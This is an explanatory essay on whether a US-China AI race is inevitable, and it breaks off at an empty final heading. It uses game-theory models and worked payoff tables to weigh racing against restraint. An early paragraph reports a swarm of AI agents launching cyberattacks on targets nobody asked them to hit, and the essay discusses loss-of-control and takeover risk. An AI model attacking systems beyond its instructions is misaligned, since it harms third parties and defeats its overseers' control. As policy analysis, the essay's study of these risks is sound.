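# Is a geopolitical AI race inevitable or chosen?

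## What does it mean to call an AI race inevitable?

An AI race is a contest in which states or companies develop artificial intelligence faster, sacrificing some safety or other goals, because they fear a rival will develop it first. Most talk of such a race concerns the United States and China. Many officials and company heads believe neither country can avoid it. Their critics answer that governments and companies choose to race and could choose not to.

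Two remarks from September 2026 show the disagreement. On 13 September a reporter in Ireland asked President Donald Trump whether the AI industry should slow down, as Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had urged the day before. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). On 17 September the commentator Dave Karpf took the opposite view in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), writing that "[n]othing about the AI future is inevitable."

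The stakes of an AI race depend on what people expect AI to become. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expected "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if existing trends held for another year or two. The main danger of haste is loss of control, which means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions harm them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave a small-scale warning of this danger, an incident in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could cause a catastrophe.

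Someone who calls the race inevitable may mean that racing is each side's best move whatever the other does. They may instead mean that racing is one of several stable outcomes, and that neither side can get out of it by acting alone. Or they may mean that rivalry will drive development forward whatever leaders decide. Each claim needs different evidence and gives "chosen" a different meaning.

### Racing as the best move whatever the rival does

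In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, a dominant strategy is a move that is best for a player whatever the others do. Suppose two bakeries on the same street must each decide whether to open on Sundays. Customers buy the same amount of bread each week either way. If both bakeries close, each keeps its half of the trade and the bakers get a day off. If only one opens, it takes customers from the other. If both open, they split the same trade but work an extra day for it. The numbers below show how each baker ranks the outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with baker A's rank first.

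| | B closes | B opens |
|---|---|---|
| **A closes** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A opens** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by opening on Sunday whether B closes (4 against 3) or opens (2 against 1). The same holds for B, so both open and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both closed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither defected. Both opening is also the game's only equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone.

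Amodei made an argument of this kind in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop. In the table, those countries correspond to B, which opens on Sundays whatever A does.

To argue that the race is chosen, one has to show either that the table is wrong or that the players can change it. The table would be wrong if, for example, a government feared losing control of its own AI so much that it would not want to race ahead even if its rival stood still. The bakers could change their table by asking the town to fine anyone who opens on a Sunday, which would make closing the better choice for both. Countries have no higher authority to impose such a fine, so they would need an agreement with verification, meaning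 ways for one party to check that another is keeping its word. By September Amodei was himself proposing that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while acknowledging that verification was the difficulty.

### Racing as one stable outcome of two

The stag hunt has a different structure. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) takes it from a parable by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other goes after a rabbit gets nothing. The numbers here are shares of meat.

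| | Second hunter: stag | Second hunter: rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunter: stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **First hunter: rabbit** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither hunter has a dominant strategy, because each does better by matching the other's choice. Hunting the stag yields 3 rather than 2 if the other hunter does the same, but 0 rather than 2 if the other chases rabbits. The game therefore has two equilibria, and both hunters prefer the one with the stag. Which one they reach depends on trust. With these numbers, a hunter should go for the stag only if the chance that the other will do so exceeds two in three, so two hunters who each think the other 60 percent likely to hunt the stag will both chase rabbits. Similarly, everyone at a football match would see just as well sitting down, but nobody wants to sit while the row in front is standing.

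If the AI race is a stag hunt, the stag is joint restraint and the rabbit is joint racing, and each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reflects this view, with analysts warning that the two countries risk driving humanity "off a cliff". Overcoming distrust helps in a stag hunt, but it does not help by itself in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who trusts the other completely still gains by defecting.

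Babic and Wong argued that AI competition looks more like the stag hunt because a company can shut others out of its AI models, as OpenAI did with Chinese users, yet one person's use of a model need not leave less for others. But whether a game is a stag hunt depends on how the players rank the outcomes, and a technology that many can share may still benefit whoever has it first the most. Their "stag" was also modest. It consisted of avoiding dangerous misreadings of each other and gaining from trade. Two governments could want both and still refuse to give up a lead in the most powerful systems.

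If the game is a stag hunt, "chosen" has a stronger meaning than it has for the bakers, because once both sides expected the better outcome, it would be stable without a fine or an inspector. In *The Race Nobody Voted For* (2026), the technology writer Luise Freese mocked the reasoning of race advocates as "we have to race because there is a race". That reasoning is circular, but a hunter who expects the others to chase rabbits reasons the same way, and is right to if the others do chase them.

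### Development that goes on whatever leaders decide

The third claim attributes the race to the insecurity of states or the money behind the industry, rather than to the decisions of presidents and chief executives. On this view, work would continue even if a leader ordered a slowdown. A University of Technology Sydney headline from October 2026 begins *The US and China cannot slow the AI race*, but it adds that the two countries can make the race safer. That is a large concession. If an AI race means speed at some cost in safety, rapid development might be unavoidable while cutting corners remains a choice.

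Freese rejected the claim of inevitability: "Technological development is not weather." She argued that people decide the investment, ownership, regulation and procurement that shape its speed. Supporting this argument requires examples of decisions that changed the pace, or would have, and September 2026 provides a partial one. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown, and that Trump and his allies dismissed their concerns as overblown or self-serving. Amodei's plan included an agreement among companies in democracies to limit the rate of progress, and he noted that some such coordination is legally difficult without government support. So at least one way to slow development depended on a political decision, though it is unclear whether the slowdown would have lasted once Chinese developers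 caught up.

### Choices inside an equilibrium

Both bakers choose to open on Sundays, each for a good reason, and the result is stable but worse for both. "Inevitable" and "chosen" are poor alternatives because an equilibrium is made of choices. It is more useful to ask whether a government or company had a better option, given what it expected the others to do.

Whether an AI race is inevitable can depend on when one asks. An actor may have no better option today than to race, yet have helped create that situation. In July 2025 Trump declared that America "started the AI race" and would win it, as Axios reported in *AI's global race in the dark* (2025). If he was right that America started it, someone once had an alternative, but it does not follow that anyone has one now.

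### Which race?

Trump and Karpf were also talking about different races. Trump meant the rivalry between two states, and Karpf meant a few companies competing for market share and investors' money. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) called both races "barely controlled". One may be inevitable even if the other is not, because a government can bind the companies on its territory by law, as the town binds the bakers, but nobody can bind Washington and Beijing that way. Still, the race between states can block a way out of the race between companies. When the company heads asked for a slowdown among companies, the president turned them down because of China.

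The prize varies too. In the contest for the first AGI, many advocates of racing believe the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. If that is right, second place is worth very little and racing looks close to a dominant strategy. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputed this, arguing that AI has no single finish line, that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect because they cannot design their successors, whereas Amodei reported that AI's growing ability to do so had been speeding up progress since about the summer of 2026. A short lead in AI might matter more if it compounds.

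Military use and adoption across the economy are each a separate contest. Military use includes ordinary tools, such as software that picks out people and objects in drone video. On adoption, the consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) wrote that the United States "must win the race for global adoption", meaning that it must sell chips, cloud services and models that foreign governments and firms prefer to Chinese ones, partly on price. A country can do well at that without reaching AGI first, and its rival can do well at the same time.

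In written testimony to the House of Representatives, Beall (2025) distinguished between these contests. He wanted America to outcompete China commercially and militarily, but held that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and might call for a treaty. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was less specific in April 2026 when he said, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over" (quoted in Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*). His claim is hard to test without knowing which contest he meant.

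### How talk of a race grew after 2017

The race narrative is the public account that the United States and China are competing for AI supremacy and that one of them must win. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traced American fears of losing back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The article draws on a paper by critics of the narrative, but the events it describes are public record. In 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military. Two years later a national commission on AI led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and called for more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

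According to *A Costly Illusion of Control* in The Cairo Review, a general worry about the misuse of advanced AI narrowed to a worry about China over 2021 and 2022, and Washington restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022. ChatGPT appeared the following month. Officials in the Biden administration then took up the idea that AGI was near and that whoever built it first would dominate for good. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, observed that over two years the leading AI developers had also gone from promising benefits for all humanity to describing a zero-sum contest between nations.

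The Trump administration also talked about winning the AI race, but it pursued a different policy. Several of its officials doubted that AGI was close, and for David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", as Transformer reported. Biden's officials had withheld chips from China to win the race. In May 2025 Sacks cited the need to win it as a reason to sell advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to *The Real AI Race* in Foreign Affairs.

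## What payoffs leave racing as the only stable outcome?

Whether two countries in an AI race face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how much each would gain by racing alone and how much both would lose if haste led to disaster. Researchers disagree about which game it is. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, treats races to build more capable AI as prisoner's dilemmas. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts from a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue instead that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. Putting numbers on the gains and losses shows which assumptions each view requires.

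### A race between two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a simple model for the American research organisation RAND. Two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between careful development and accelerated development, which takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI first. The model has four quantities:

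- A is what the first country to build AGI gains.
- B is what the second country gains, since it can still adopt the technology later. Normally B is smaller than A.
- x is the chance that a careful country comes first when its rival accelerates. It is below one half.
- c is the cost that both countries pay if either of them accelerates. It covers loss of control, misuse (for example, to make biological weapons) and conflict between great powers.

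If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. Joint restraint is therefore worth (A + B)/2 to each, and joint racing is worth (A + B)/2 − c.

Consider a country that expects its rival to be careful. Accelerating would raise its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, an increase of 0.5 − x, and coming first rather than second is worth A − B. Accelerating would also bring the cost c, which nobody would otherwise pay. So the country should accelerate if

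(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If a state expects its rival to accelerate, accelerating too would raise its chance of coming first from x to 0.5, the same increase as before. But being careful would no longer avoid c, because the rival's acceleration already exposes both of them to it. The state should therefore accelerate however large c is.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. Each country then does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, so joint racing is the only stable outcome. When c is greater, each country does best by matching the other, and the game is a stag hunt.

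Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. The gain from speed is then 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If c is 1, the payoffs are as follows, with Country 1's listed first.

| c = 1 | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 is careful** | 6, 6 | 3.4, 6.6 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 6.6, 3.4 | 5, 5 |

Country 1 gets 6.6 rather than 6 by accelerating against a careful rival, and 5 rather than 3.4 by accelerating against a hasty one. As in the bakers' problem, both countries accelerate and each get 5, although each would have got 6 if both had been careful.

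If c is 3, the gain from speed is still 1.6 but no longer covers the cost.

| c = 3 | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 is careful** | 6, 6 | 1.4, 4.6 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 4.6, 1.4 | 3, 3 |

A country that races alone now gets 4.6 instead of 6, so it prefers restraint as long as its rival is also restrained. If the rival races, it still prefers racing, which gets it 3, to restraint, which gets it 1.4. Joint restraint and joint racing are therefore both stable, as in the stag hunt.

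The game becomes a stag hunt when c exceeds 1.6, but a lower c is enough if speed brings a smaller gain. If second place were worth 6 rather than 2, the gain from speed would fall to 0.8, and a c of 1 would make the game a stag hunt. The same is true if a careful country kept a 40 percent chance of coming first. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe can therefore still deny that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, by arguing that the winner would not gain much over the runner-up.

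Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, changed two payoffs in the game they thought advocates of racing had in mind. In that game, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They lowered the payoff for joint racing from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3 because AGI might not bring a decisive strategic advantage. A small lead might not be enough to dominate a rival, and the rival could steal the model or sabotage the data centres.

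Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concluded that racing was no longer the dominant strategy, but their revised numbers barely support restraint. Against a careful rival, racing and holding back both yield 3. Against a racing rival, racing yields 1 and holding back yields 0. Racing is never worse and sometimes better, so a country with the slightest doubt about its rival would still race. For restraint to be stable, a country that races alone must do clearly worse than it would if both held back. They did give a reason to think it would, which is that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, but they left this out of their numbers.

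### How much trust restraint needs

When the RAND game is a stag hunt, a country should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will also hold back is greater than the gain from speed divided by c. With c at 3, that threshold is 1.6/3, or about 53 percent. With c at 16, it would be 10 percent. A country therefore needs less trust in its rival to justify restraint when racing is more dangerous.

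Katzke and Futerman concluded from this relationship that verification "could be far from perfect" and still hold an agreement together. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 12 percent likely to do the same.

Holding back requires much more trust in another example from the same paper. In this example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. It also believes that if it doesn't build, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, leading to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. It considers both outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would not build.

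In the first example, joint racing is nearly as bad as being beaten. In the second, a country that races has a 90 percent chance of coming through safely, while a country that lets its rival win loses everything. Both can be stag hunts, but inspections that could satisfy a country in the first example might be far from sufficient for one in the second.

### A threshold for the chance of disaster

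In August 2026 a philosophy teacher posted a different model on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a common topic. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* responds to two writers who thought no agreement could last. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in 2024 that arms control would be unstable because either side could too easily break out and race to superintelligence. Hunter Ash had argued that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but that building AGI and "firing" it are the same act, so a country that held back would have no means of retaliation. Ash concluded that deterrence could not work unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%".

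In the post's model, W is the value of winning, D is the size of the loss in a disaster, and p is the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing happens and both get 0. A side that builds alone gets W if it keeps control and loses D if it does not, so on average it gets (1 − p)W − pD. Joint restraint is stable if that figure is below zero, which means

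p > W/(W + D).

If a disaster would be as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is 50 percent, close to Ash's figure. It falls to 10 percent if the disaster would be nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it would be 99 times as bad. The post calls the ninefold ratio conservative because a disaster would mean complete loss of human control and probably extinction.

For example, let W be 10 and D be 90. At a 5 percent chance of disaster, a side that builds alone can expect 9.5 − 4.5 = 5, which is better than 0, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, it can expect 8 − 18 = −10, so it would rather not build unless the other side does.

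The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. If neither side builds, nobody loses, so only the hope of winning could tempt a country that trusts its rival to keep to a pause. Fear of losing matters when trust is incomplete. In the 20 percent case, if the harm from losing is 10, a country needs to be 44 percent sure that its rival will keep to the pause. If the harm is 30, it needs to be 62 percent sure.

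In Abraham and colleagues' RAND model, by contrast, the value of second place does affect the threshold, because one country builds AGI first even if both are careful, and the other comes second. Restraint in that model means building AGI more slowly, whereas in the post it means not building superintelligence. A treaty that only slowed both countries would still leave each worrying about who would come first.

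The argument goes back at least to *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), which imagined two players with 10 units each to lose. A player who builds AI loses 1 unit, and a lone builder who avoids disaster takes the other's 10. With a 50 percent chance of disaster, a lone builder can expect −1, a player who lets the other build alone −10, and two builders −6 each. Each player does best by copying the other. With the same stakes, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of disaster is below 45 percent. Above 90 percent, a player does better not to build even if the other player builds.

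### Could winning be worth as much as a disaster would cost?

One reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objected in the comments that W, the value of winning, might be at least as large as D, the harm from a disaster. A disaster would kill everyone, but the winner might get to use the resources of the reachable universe for whatever it values. If W were three times D, restraint would be stable only if the chance of disaster were above 75 percent.

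The reader doubted that real leaders calculate like this, and thought most people would want to avoid even a modest chance of killing everyone. But the reader also raised a more personal version of the objection, which is that superintelligence might cure ageing, so a leader who expects to die in a few decades could live almost indefinitely by getting it quickly. The post's author replied that most decision-makers are not thinking about life extension either, though the heads of AI companies might be. The reader answered that leaders would start to think about life extension at about the same time as they started to take extinction seriously, because both ideas follow from taking superintelligence seriously.

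The author's reply is weak because it depends on what leaders currently happen to ignore. A better reply applies to governments that mainly want security. Much of what they would gain by winning is protection from a rival's dominance, and a pause that both sides kept would give them that protection too. Their W is therefore smaller than talk of winning or losing everything suggests. This argument does not apply to a leader who wants dominance for its own sake, or who wants the cures and the wealth soon enough to enjoy them.

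In the same exchange, the reader suggested that losing might be tolerable, since a rival's values may overlap with one's own. The author agreed that if winning gains more than losing costs, and the chance of disaster is very low, both sides prefer joint racing to joint restraint. Game theorists call this game deadlock, and racing is also its only stable outcome. With W at 10, a loss of 2 for the loser, D at 90 and a 2 percent chance of disaster, two racers can each expect about 2.1, against 0 if neither builds. Neither would want a treaty, even with perfect inspections. People who think AI is nearly safe and its benefits will spread widely may have a game like this in mind, and it is a mistake to tell them they are trapped.

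### Why joint racing stays stable

In the RAND model, raising the danger makes joint restraint stable, but joint racing also stays stable however high the danger gets. With c at 10, two racing countries get −4 each. A country that held back while the other raced would get −5.6, so both keep racing even though each expects a loss. The same is true of the LessWrong model unless disaster is certain.

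Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, found a similar effect in a model where each side decides when to deploy AGI. Because a disaster would hit both sides whoever caused it, the harm doesn't affect the choice between deploying and waiting. A larger disaster therefore doesn't deter the race, but it does widen the range of conditions in which both sides deploy at an expected loss. Tan explained that the result differs from that of Abraham and colleagues because their countries choose before a race begins, whereas Tan's are already in one. As remedies, Tan proposed making whoever deploys unsafe AGI liable for the harm, or making the winner share the prize.

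All these results assume that one racer is enough to expose everyone to the full risk. Under this assumption, once a rival is racing, joining in adds no danger and improves one's chance of winning. Abraham and colleagues listed this as a limitation of their model and noted that the game would change if a second racer made catastrophe more likely.

Suppose the second country to race lowers both countries' payoffs by a further amount, k. With the earlier numbers, a country that joins a race still gains 1.6 from its higher chance of winning, but it now loses k. If k is more than 1.6, a country should hold back even when its rival races. That gives four possible games.

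| | Second racer adds less than 1.6 | Second racer adds more than 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **First racer costs less than 1.6** | Both race (prisoner's dilemma) | One races and the other holds back (chicken) |
| **First racer costs more than 1.6** | Both race or both hold back (stag hunt) | Both hold back |

Chicken is named after two drivers heading straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The top left cell is the only one where joint racing is the sole stable outcome. There, neither the first racer nor the second adds much danger compared with what a country can gain from speed. In the bottom right cell, racing is a mistake whatever the rival does. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also found conditions in which both countries pause out of self-interest, which they called "Safe Harmony".

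There are two reasons to think a second racer would add some danger. First, a careful country might still build AGI before a racer does. The RAND model subtracts c from both countries' payoffs whenever either accelerates, even in that case. If only AGI built in haste were dangerous, a country that stayed careful would keep a 30 percent chance of getting there first with a safer system, and it would lose that chance by joining the race. With c at 6, holding back against a racer would then be worth 4.4 − 0.7 × 6 = 0.2, and joining the race would be worth 0.

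The second reason is that the loser's AI might also escape control. The LessWrong model assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's AI matters. The author conceded in the comments that without this assumption, restraint could become the only stable outcome when the chance of disaster is high. If W is again 10 and D is 90, and two projects each have an independent 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 36 percent. Two racers can then expect −32.4 each, while a country that holds back against a lone racer can expect −26. In TIME in 2023, Grace compared AI to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Each runner adds to the strain, so someone else running is a poor reason to start.

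Advocates of racing answer that if a rival is already racing, most of the danger exists whatever one does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum took no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless. They replied that no such certainty exists, partly because a country's own racing makes its rival more likely to race. That reply avoids the harder case, where the decision depends on how much danger a second project adds. It might add little if both projects used the same methods, because a flaw that ruined one would probably ruin the other. It might add a lot if each project could fail in its own way, or if a close finish led both to drop their remaining precautions.

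### How leaders see the danger and the prize

Leaders act on their own estimates of the cost and the prize. Abraham and colleagues assumed that the two countries share these estimates, but if they disagree, the less worried country can decide the outcome for both. Suppose that one government thinks c is 1 and the other thinks it is 3. The first accelerates whatever its rival does. The second would be careful with a careful rival, but against a racing one it expects 3 from accelerating and 1.4 from being careful, so it accelerates too. Joint racing is then the only stable outcome, even though the second government believes it is in a stag hunt. Preventing a race would therefore take more than persuading one government of the danger.

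Most of what is publicly known about these estimates comes from company heads, who do not decide whether the United States signs a treaty. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it "definitely non-zero". An estimate of 10 percent is enough to make restraint stable if a disaster would be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good. Trump, who does decide this, has played down the danger and stressed the importance of winning. Taken at face value, his statements imply a low c and a large gap between A and B, which would make the race a prisoner's dilemma. According to the post, Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, but this does not show how likely he thinks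 it is.

Leaders' actions don't reveal what they believe, either. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, pointed out that many people building AI very fast doesn't mean that building it fast is in their interest. Chess champions might play hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. A government that races may think the danger is small compared with the prize, or it may think the danger is enormous but expect its rival to race anyway. The two governments would behave differently only if they could see that the rival had held back. The first would then keep racing, and the second would stop.

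## How do a lead, uncertainty and repeated play change the answer?

In the RAND and LessWrong models, two equally capable countries each choose only once. In practice one country is usually ahead, neither can be sure by how much, and both can change course after seeing what the other does. These complications can make restraint easier or harder, sometimes for only one of them.

### What rivals know about each other

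*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presented the first formal model of an AI race that erodes safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

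A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the level of enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When the maximum capability, μ, is large, skill mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by dropping its precautions.

In the first case, no team knows even its own capability, so all n teams reason alike. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth e times the safety level. The cut also raises the risk of disaster, but this only matters if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. Teams therefore choose the safety level at which the gain and loss balance, μ/(en), or full safety if that figure is above 1.

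If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners and strong ones can afford to be careful. If everyone knows everyone's capability, what matters is the gap between the top two. The leading team's safety level is its lead divided by e. If it were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to drop its own precautions and overtake. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

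| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 2** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and so does having fewer teams in most cases. Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities makes it more dangerous. Ignorance is always safest, and among bitter rivals the worst case is usually when everyone knows where everyone stands. Two teams are quite often close in capability, and when both know it, they race hard. When capabilities are private, a reckless winner is rarer, because one emerges only if every team is weak. The third row is an exception, because openness is safer than secrecy when enmity is low and cutting corners helps a lot.

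Every team in this model has to build AI, so the model can't show whether development itself is inevitable. Its results do suggest that recklessness isn't inevitable, since the same technology can carry a risk of 0 or 67 percent depending on who is competing and what they know. People can also change enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues suggested sharing discoveries and merging projects. But in the model, a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's success. Anyone who thinks extinction would be much worse than losing has reason to expect more caution than the table implies.

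Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. Luck also affects the outcome in their model, and a number they call decisiveness sets how much. At a decisiveness of 6, a country whose score is 0.1 ahead of its rival's wins about 65 percent of the time. As decisiveness rises, even the smallest lead becomes enough to win.

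In the model, openness has two opposite effects. Countries that learn they are far apart compete less, while countries that learn they are close abandon safety to get in front. The second effect dominates only when the race is highly decisive, because otherwise dropping precautions gains them too little. In a worked example with two countries and enmity at 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy until decisiveness passes about 6, then more dangerous. Whether governments should reveal how far their AI has come therefore depends on how clear the path to AGI is.

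Emery-Xu and colleagues used the atomic bomb to illustrate how decisiveness can grow. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of what a bomb required, and American spending rose sharply. The example is only suggestive, because the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have increased secrecy and spending anyway.

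If confidence about the path encourages recklessness, then false confidence does too. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that hype about fast and certain progress could needlessly add to the danger. Their example was talk that human-level AI was imminent, which looks much less like hype now than it did in 2023. Whether or not that example is hype, a government that wrongly believes a small extra effort will decide the race has the same reason to cut corners as one that is right.

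Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered what happens when the loser's tests can cause a disaster as well as the winner's. Both countries then take less care, because each one's precautions protect it less when the other can still cause a disaster. The earlier calculation, in which a second racer who adds danger gives a country a reason to hold back, made a different assumption. It added a new risk on top of the first, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues divided responsibility for safety between the two countries.

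### A leader and a follower

Roussel and colleagues also had countries trade safety for speed, but they allowed losing control to be far worse than losing the race. They also gave each country only two options, on the grounds that governments make coarse choices. A country can race, with a safety level, s, of 0.85, so that its AI has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster if it wins. Or it can pause, with a safety level of 1 and no such chance. Four quantities decide which is better:

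- Δ is the gap in capability between the leader and the follower.
- W is the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so if W is 1, the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost of losing control, which both countries pay. If C is 3, a disaster is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
- σ is uncertainty. The smaller it is, the more reliably the more capable country wins.

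When both countries choose the same policy, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), which is 50 percent if there is no gap. A country that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp(B), where B is (1 − s)/σ. When σ is 0.1, exp(B) is about 4.5, so a country that races alone against an equal rival wins 82 percent of the time.

Each country then has two thresholds for C, which makes four in all. Let q be the chance that a country loses when both choose the same policy. The country will pause alongside a pausing rival if

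C > W(1 − exp(−B))q/(1 − s) − 1,

and it will pause even if its rival races if

C > sW(exp(B) − 1)q/(1 − s) − 1.

With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the right-hand sides are about 5.18q − 1 and 19.73q − 1. For two equal countries, q is one half, so the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9.

If C is 1, each country gets 0.50 when both pause, but a country that races alone gets 0.57, so both race. If C is 3, a country that races alone gets only 0.33, so it prefers to pause if its rival pauses. But if its rival races, it gets −0.19 by pausing and −0.03 by racing, so it prefers to race. This is a stag hunt, because each country's best choice is to match its rival. If C is 10, a country whose rival races gets −1.04 by pausing and about −1.08 by racing, so both pause, whatever they expect of each other.

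A gap gives the two countries different thresholds, because the follower is more likely to lose and so has more to gain from speed.

| Gap (leader's chance when both choose alike) | Both race | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0 (50%)** | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| **0.1 (73%)** | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
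| **0.2 (88%)** | C below 1.35 | never | 1.35 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues called these four situations Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony. In Subversion, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather act safely, even if its rival races. The follower accepts the risk of racing because it would raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. An American official who says that China would keep racing if the United States paused could therefore be right, and a pause could still be America's best policy.

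A lead can make a joint pause easier or harder to reach, depending on its size and on whether the countries trust each other. With a gap of 0.2, the countries need no trust to reach a joint pause once C passes 3.6. Two equal countries can't be sure of a joint pause without trust until C reaches 8.9, but if they trust each other, they can pause together at any C above 1.6. A small lead of 0.1 widens the range in which both race, because the follower is tempted to catch up and the leader isn't far enough ahead to ignore it.

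Uncertainty makes restraint easier. If σ doubles to 0.2, the thresholds for two equal countries fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing improves a country's chances less. A smaller prize has a similar effect. With σ back at 0.1 and W at 0.7, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 5.9.

In some models, the follower does not always gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy technologies before learning how to make them safe, finds that a follower waits until it catches up before using a risky technology if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the follower is not very capable. This result is closer to that of Roussel and colleagues than it looks, because setting W to 1 makes the countries as hostile as their model allows. With W at 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the follower would stop racing against a pausing leader at a C of about 1.3 instead of 3.6.

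### Is a pause that can win a moratorium?

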